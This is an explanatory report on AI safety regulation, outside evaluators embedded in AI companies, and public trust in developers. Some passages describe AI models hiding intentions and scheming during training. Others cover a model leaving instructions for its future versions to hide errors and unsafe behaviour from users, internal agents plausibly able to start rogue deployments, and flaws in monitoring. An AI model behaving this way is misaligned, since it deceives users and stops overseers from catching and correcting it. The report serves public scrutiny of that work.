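In California, the first public dispute over a framework began within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, according to the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the associated safeguards.

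The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that a High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. The company replied that they were needed only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

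Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It took precautions on cybersecurity because it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. Yet it admitted having no definitive way to measure autonomy, and still concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgement that no precautions were necessary there.

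The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty appears to have followed. The complaint shows one benefit of the law, since outsiders could compare a binding promise with a published account of what the company did. It also shows how much depends on wording that the company chose. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, other developers would learn that vague frameworks are safer to publish than precise ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and change it when necessary.

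### Whether disclosure has changed practice

Before either law took effect, researchers measured how well companies kept voluntary promises. From 2023 onwards, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

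A company that scored zero may still have had excellent security for its weights and said nothing about it, perhaps for sound reasons. But outsiders could not tell such a company from one that had done nothing, so the promise gave them little assurance.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that the average had fallen to 40, from 58 in the 2024 edition that Bommasani and colleagues used. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A high score also doesn't mean that a company is safer. IBM disclosed more about its models than the frontier developers did, but its models were also less capable and so probably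 less dangerous.

Both studies appeared before SB 53 came into force, so they provide only a baseline. In the 2025 index, companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens to their models after release. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include any of this information, so full compliance might barely raise companies' scores. The EU rules do require a summary of training data.

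Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of frameworks before and after SB 53. A fair comparison would examine what companies did, such as whether they delayed releases or strengthened safeguards because a framework required it, since a framework can be better written without any change in practice. METR (2025) published an example framework in November, based on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, with sections on outside evaluators, risk reports on internal use, and record keeping. Templates like this make compliance easier and may help a company notice something it had overlooked. They also make it easy to produce a framework that looks complete without changing anything else.

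The Code's extra detail does not entirely prevent this. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a developer can satisfy the Code while disclosing little, because the developer decides what is relevant and how to describe it. Two of her three examples come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but the card did not distinguish it from a technical finding. The card also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its training to behave well.

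Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers must make such judgements, and require each developer to explain its choice at every point. This would make frameworks easier to compare without dictating their content. It would also add a lot of paperwork, and a company could write these explanations as mechanically as Provan's apprentice fills in a "Take 5".

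### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company can revise a voluntary promise when circumstances change, with little consequence beyond some criticism. Once the promise is enforceable, a cautious lawyer will advise making it vaguer or leaving it out. Anthropic seemed to provide an example on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, when it released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it had maintained since 2023, without the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

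Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (February 2026) that stopping training at Anthropic while rivals pressed ahead would not help anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In effect, Anthropic replaced a commitment about its conduct with more disclosure, promising regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that the public can use to judge the company.

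Critics replied that the pledge had mattered because it would bind the company when stopping would put it at a disadvantage. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on transparency but told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A pause by the most careful developer could leave less careful ones ahead, as Anthropic argued, but if every developer reasoned this way about the others, none would stop.

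There are good reasons to doubt that SB 53 caused the change. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. OpenAI had also made a similar change in April 2025, well before SB 53 became law, when its revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition explains both changes, whereas SB 53 could explain only Anthropic's.

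SB 53's penalties are also too small to explain much. Suppose that keeping a pledge to pause would cost a developer $500 million in lost sales. California would fine the developer at most $1 million per violation for breaking the pledge, so the fine by itself would hardly affect the decision. In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would face a fine of up to $600 million if breaking the pledge also infringed the AI Act, so keeping it might be cheaper. The larger fines should also give developers a stronger incentive to promise less in the EU, although the Code partly counteracts this by prescribing what a framework must cover. This comparison understates the deterrent in both places because a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and legal fees.

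Anthropic's separate documents still suggest a subtler version of the problem. If a developer keeps its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and writes a plainer document for the regulator, the law enforces only the plainer one. A court would have to decide whether the California attorney general could treat the voluntary policy as part of the framework. A company that advertised a voluntary policy it did not follow might still violate the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

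Anthropic no longer had a pledge to pause, but it still paused some of its riskier training after the summer's incidents, as did OpenAI. These pauses were temporary and narrower than the general pause Anthropic had once promised. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that such restraint would spread, arguing that only the leading companies were in a position to exercise it.

### What compliance costs inside AI companies

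Nobody has published a measurement of displacement inside an AI company. Measuring it would require knowing how many hours safety staff spent on system cards, risk reports and regulators' questions before and after the laws took effect, and what work they gave up. Developers may have these figures but do not publish them.

Official estimates give almost no indication of what it costs to test a frontier model for its ability to help build a weapon. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. That estimate concerned products such as software for screening job applicants, and it came before the EU had rules for general-purpose models. The Code acknowledges only that assessing and reducing systemic risk deserves "significant investment of time and resources".

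Part of that investment is useful safety work. Finding a dangerous ability through an evaluation may help prevent harm, but rewriting the results for several regulators probably does not. Both laws try to limit this rewriting. California accepts an existing system card, and the Code lets signatories reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a limit on testing, proposing that developers report scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They acknowledge that the more complex tests need a lot of computing infrastructure and are hard to run reliably.

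Regulators' questions add work that is harder to plan for. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, wrote that the AI Office's "simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggested. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions about systemic risk. His firm earns money from such work, so he has a reason to emphasise its difficulty, but he had also seen the requests.

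Former safety staff have complained more prominently about commercial pressure than about compliance. When Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's long-term safety team in May 2024, before either law applied, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His complaint matters for the argument about displacement because a company that saves time on compliance could just as easily spend it on the next product as on safety research. A binding duty might also protect a safety team's budget, since managers cannot cut work that the law requires. Leike's account makes this plausible, but it does not show that SB 53 or the Code has had that effect.

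Compliance costs could also affect who competes. Suppose every developer spends $5 million a year writing frameworks, producing reports and answering regulators. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Large developers might therefore welcome rules that hold back smaller rivals, as critics of OpenAI's proposals suspected.

The laws mostly exempt small companies. In California, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue needs no framework or summaries of catastrophic risk and faces none of the act's fines. The Code allows small and medium-sized firms to comply in simpler ways. The burden is therefore heaviest, relative to size, for companies just above the threshold. A start-up controlled by a larger company may also fall above it, because California counts the revenue of affiliates. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a small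 company could train a very capable model before it earned much money. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller developers' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might then need to legislate again.

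## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Readers of a safety framework or system card see only what the developer wrote. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let some outsiders see more by admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies. No law required this, and the companies negotiated the terms in private. Those terms largely determine whether an evaluator can find something unwelcome and tell the public about it.

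Outside testers had usually worked less closely with AI companies. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve what it published. In September, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into the laboratories, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised "employee-like access", and critics have since held OpenAI to that promise.

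### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier scheme with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR has similar publication rights and much wider access. It was the only evaluator in the top tier when the scheme began, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

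OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

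The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from Reuters and UA.News, except those on funding, which come from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo's come from its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
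|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Nonprofits were to use their own funds | No public terms |
| People | Six | Six |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Code, datasets, training results and intermediate versions of particular models, for agreed claims and periods |
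| Whom they may interview | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| How long they stay | No public end date | Four months |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | OpenAI, for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
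| Who can block publication | Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings | OpenAI cannot demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can hold back what staff said |
| Power to stop training or a release | No public provision | No public provision |

In both arrangements, as the last row shows, an evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can tell the company and, in time, the public, but the company decides whether to stop. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Those inspectors report to an agency with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR's only leverage is what it can publish.

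### Why Apollo wants to see the training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published four months before OpenAI announced the work, explains the reasoning behind Apollo's assignment. Apollo worries about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. A finished model that schemes will escape detection only if it can both limit its misbehavior to times when nobody can catch it and reason too obscurely for testers to work out what it would do in other circumstances.

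Training produces a series of intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may show a bad tendency openly because it cannot yet hide it well. Later training may then remove the visible signs without removing the tendency. In that case, an evaluator who tests only the finished model would see the weakest evidence of the problem.

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model able to tell a test from real use could behave well in tests and differently in real use. Even without deception, test results may not carry over to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

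If a developer's staff notice alarming reasoning in a checkpoint, they might train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Apollo argues that this may be sensible once, but that doing it every time something alarming appears may teach the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless. Nobody could detect this from the finished model, and the training data alone might not reveal it either. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints, inspect the data and rewards that shaped them, and review a record of what the developer saw and how it responded.

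Some evidence suggests that examining training can expose problems of this kind. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. But OpenAI discovered and published this itself, so the case is stronger evidence for examining training than for having outsiders do it. The July break-in supports examining internal use, since a check that began only when a model was ready for release would have come too late.

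Apollo argues for outside evaluators because developers may have no commercial reason to look for hidden tendencies that do not affect the product. Developers study their training runs closely, but mainly to fix faults that would make the product worse. Apollo also has the impression that their alignment teams are rushed and short of resources. It is sceptical of selling outside assessments as a debugging service, because developers are already better than outsiders at finding the faults they care about.

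It also argues that assessments can run during training and so need not delay a release. That would remove one drawback of outside testing, but evaluators would still need time from the researchers who understand the training run. If those researchers also do the company's safety work, they would have somewhat less time for it.

Apollo acknowledges that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet observed a scheming model of the kind it fears outside an experiment. Evaluators therefore don't know exactly what to look for, even with perfect access. Apollo also intended to carry out such assessments itself, so it had an interest in persuading developers that the assessments were necessary.

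### What evaluators have found so far

Apollo has promised two reports on its work at OpenAI, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and detection. The fullest example of what embedded evaluators can produce is an earlier pilot that METR and Redwood ran inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

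OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked this. If OpenAI's account is correct, two outsiders, one from each organisation, improved its safety practice in three weeks, which is a good result for very little staff time. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

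OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the faults were or whether the omissions mattered. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is an improvement on this arrangement.

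METR had also done a less intrusive study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. It reached the broader conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run autonomously without human knowledge. METR had not predicted the July break-in, but its warning was close enough to show that an accurate assessment does not guarantee an adequate response.

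### Too few people, chosen by the company

Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee does, and that a team that tries to keep up will have little time for its own tests.

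Suppose that a company produces 500 internal risk documents in a month and the evaluators can read 100 of them closely. If they choose at random, they have a 20% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one document, and about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of seeing one that has left traces in five. A small team is much more likely to catch a widespread fault than an isolated one. It can improve its chances by reading the riskiest documents first, and staff who don't know which documents the team will read have some reason to take care with all of them.

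Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand, who owns another security company, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The two positions are compatible because a small team can find real faults, as the summer pilot showed, but cannot assure the public that no others exist. Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

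The companies also choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, does not meet that standard. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

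METR is much less exposed to financial pressure from Anthropic, because nonprofits working with the company were to use their own money and METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But even an evaluator with its own money depends on the company for access. Economists have tested how much the source of payment matters for auditors in other industries.

Mowshowitz, who criticised OpenAI's terms, considered all four evaluators it chose credible. He cited a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. If true, this is strong evidence that Goodfire is not simply looking for OpenAI's money. OpenAI could have found easier reviewers if it had wanted a flattering report, and it may choose them next time if these evaluators embarrass it.

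### Negotiated access and publication

Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose any redactions and the limits they place on access.

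The companies' fear is reasonable. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that someone can pass on in a few sentences, such as the design of a model. Making evaluators work on the developer's computers can protect bulk data, but it doesn't stop them from remembering an idea. METR has also had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole an access key for public models in the first and probed METR's public systems in the second, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

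Even so, a secret design may be what makes a model dangerous. Three OpenAI researchers, whom the company later dismissed, had warned colleagues that new designs could make models more capable and harder to understand or control. Anthropic does not let METR see its models' architecture, so METR may be unable to investigate that risk fully there.

OpenAI's restrictions on interviews drew the sharpest criticism. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Most employees with something embarrassing to report about the company would probably not want it involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to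 talk to staff at all and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule partly protects against rumour, but it lets OpenAI keep its staff's most damaging testimony out of a report. OpenAI had legal reasons to want this control. ITPro reported that California had sued the company the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

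OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this area of work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

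These assignments could produce valuable evidence about models. They seem less suited to finding out whether managers ignored a warning, which METR and Redwood also could not investigate after the break-in. METR is better placed to do this at Anthropic, where it can talk to staff more freely and publish findings on the company's practices as well as its models.

### The three dismissed researchers

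OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry. The three published a letter on 8 October saying that the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

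Korbak said that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which had been part of his job. He said the company gave him nothing in writing. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. OpenAI's stated reason for firing Wang was her access to an executive's email. She said that the company had given her the access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

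OpenAI said that all three fired safety researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Its public statement, quoted in The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), cited a breach of trust but did not describe the violations. OpenAI did not publicly link the dismissals to METR, which declined to comment.

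The Wall Street Journal later reported, in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that OpenAI believed the three had leaked information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with that person. This explains why OpenAI was suspicious, but people also use disappearing messages for innocent reasons, and nobody has published evidence of what these messages contained. The three maintain that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right.

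The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, but Korbak thought the company had still given outside auditors much less access, and wrote that it was quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make an embedded evaluator's work harder, because employees must now guess how much they can safely say. SB 53's own protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator.

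### The White House accord and the laws on audits

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The parties agreed milestones on 3 December. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that Trump called the accord "morally binding". However, it is voluntary and carries no legal penalties, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and the government's goodwill.

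OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but pointed out that Altman's pledge of 12 September had gone further. A company that makes only a general promise of independent assessment can choose its evaluator, define a narrow assignment and count the result as compliance. The accord may still have done some good, because companies that had never proposed embedded evaluators publicly committed to some form of outside scrutiny.

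State law offers a firmer basis. SB 813 and AB 1405 create a new audit framework in California that could decide questions developers and evaluators now settle by private contract, including how independent an auditor must be. Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory from 2028, long after Apollo's four months at OpenAI will have ended.

A developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can end a voluntary arrangement. A legal duty prevents this and also covers developers that would never have volunteered. But legally required audits may be shallower. A reluctant company can give an auditor only what the statute requires, whereas Anthropic has volunteered office space and wide access to its internal systems. If the law turned audits into a check of documents, it would create more safety work without making AI development safer.

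Governments can learn about flaws in AI systems without compelling developers to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test advanced models by agreement with their developers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using.

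These institutes have technical expertise and do not depend on developers for income, but they do depend on them for time and access. Outside testers have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days with a model before its release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards and that other outside testers had confirmed the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no voluntary agreement required it to wait.

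## Public trust in AI developers

Few Americans trusted AI developers in 2026, and large majorities wanted independent checks on them. Experiments suggest that such checks could raise trust quite easily, because people trust an AI system much more when they hear that experts have certified it. Whether this added trust is a good thing depends on how reliable the certification is.

### What people say about the companies

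Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*). In 2023, 21% answered "a lot" or "some". That share rose to 31% in an online survey of 3,007 adults conducted from 5 to 12 May 2025 (Gallup, 2025), then fell to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

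If the 2026 sample was about as large as the 2025 sample, the four-point drop among all adults is probably more than sampling error. But the question covers every business that uses AI, including a bank that screens loan applications, so it is only a rough guide to public opinion of frontier developers.

Pollsters also find little trust in the leaders of AI and technology companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Ludwig's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% had confidence in tech leaders in a November survey by the Pew Research Center, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. The pollsters asked about different groups of leaders in different words, so these results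 do not show that trust rose in the autumn.

In YouGov polling reported by TechRadar in October 2026 (*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*), 59% of people in Britain had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. People who used AI every day were the only group with more favourable views (41%) than unfavourable ones (34%), while 76% of people who never used it had an unfavourable view. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, or people who already like the companies may use AI more. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

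The public looks less suspicious when judged by what people do, which is O'Neill's test. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe relies on the developer for very little, and may not trust the company to stop its agents from breaking into a hospital's computers.

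### Before and after the summer of 2026

A pollster measuring how the break-ins affected trust in developers would have to ask the same people, or similar samples, the same question before July and again afterwards. Gallup's question is fairly close in subject, but Gallup had published its 2026 results by the end of July, so most of its respondents had probably answered before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Other worries, such as job losses, are more likely causes of the decline. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

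Two other polls have better timing but track opinion of AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, and 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. This was up from 36% in August and the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But people had already heard about the break-in by August, and a three-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance.

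These polls therefore don't show how much trust, if any, OpenAI or its rivals lost because of the break-ins. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

### Wanting rules without trusting the rule-makers

Support for regulation is much higher than trust in the companies. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of adults would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, for RAND), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, also found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful systems. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 80% favoured letting the federal government block the release of a system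 found to pose a risk. If the government and the companies disagree about safety, 49% said the government should have the final say and 16% said the companies should.

People can want the government to regulate AI and still expect it to do the job badly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 13–15 May thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI. Pew asks separately about companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly and the government's ability to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability. If that shift reflects who holds the White House, an election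 could change which voters are reassured by the same agency's inspections.

The industry's support for regulation may not win it much trust. Verasight found that 43% of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. A third said they did not know enough to judge.

These answers don't show whether people would trust a developer more if the law regulated it. People asked this directly would be guessing how they would react. Researchers can learn more by telling some participants, chosen at random, that an AI system has passed an outside check, and comparing their trust with that of the other participants.

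### What a certificate does to trust

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments of this kind with fictional AI systems. The largest had 846 participants, recruited to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Some participants read about a system that screened job applications, others about one that recommended music. Those in the certified group saw a "trustworthy AI" label and read that a specialist foundation's panel of experts had checked the system against criteria proposed by an EU expert group. The others read that the system had no certification label.

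On a seven-point scale, the label raised average trust in the system's competence from 4.27 to 5.06, and trust in its good intentions and integrity from 3.75 to 4.69. These increases are about two-thirds and four-fifths of a standard deviation, which is large for a logo and a paragraph of text. Participants' stated intention to use the system also rose, from 3.40 to 4.04.

Real audits would probably have less effect, because most people already have opinions of OpenAI and would hear about an audit of it, if at all, from news reports that also quoted its critics. The comparison may also exaggerate the label's benefit, because telling the other group that their system had no label may have lowered their trust. The size of the effect also varies between experiments. In an earlier one with 232 people, mostly living in Germany, the same detailed label raised trust in competence by 2.63 points,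 more than three times as much.

The stakes made no detectable difference to how much credit participants gave the label, whether the system chose songs or decided if they got a job interview. de Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat a label as a shortcut and assume that the certifier has already considered the risks. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, had found stronger effects in high-stakes uses. Their interviews also showed that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well a system performs, and worries about performance are closer to what concerns people about frontier models.

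Labelling one system may also make its unlabelled competitors seem less competent. Participants who rated one labelled and one unlabelled system scored the unlabelled one 0.30 points lower for competence than participants who saw no labels. The order was random, so about half of the first group should have rated the unlabelled system before they saw the label, which makes this result harder to interpret. If the effect is real, it would be useful when the unlabelled developer is less careful, but unfair when that developer is merely too small to pay for certification or still waiting for an auditor.

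In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho tested what makes people trust an AI company by varying the company descriptions that participants read. Clear explanations of the technology and a willingness to seek and use public feedback raised trust most. Following external standards also raised trust. Technical performance and data quality mattered less, because participants assumed that the technology worked well enough for their limited use. A developer might therefore gain more trust by communicating well than by fixing its monitoring.

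### Admitting an incident

Advisers on crisis communication often tell organisations to announce their own failures before somebody else does, on the theory that this damages trust less than being exposed. The certification experiments did not test this theory, since none of their fictional systems had an accident.

The summer of 2026 allows a crude comparison of public trust in two developers whose incidents came to light differently. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI did, whereas Anthropic disclosed its own cases. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine leaders to handle AI responsibly. About 75% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei and about 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026).

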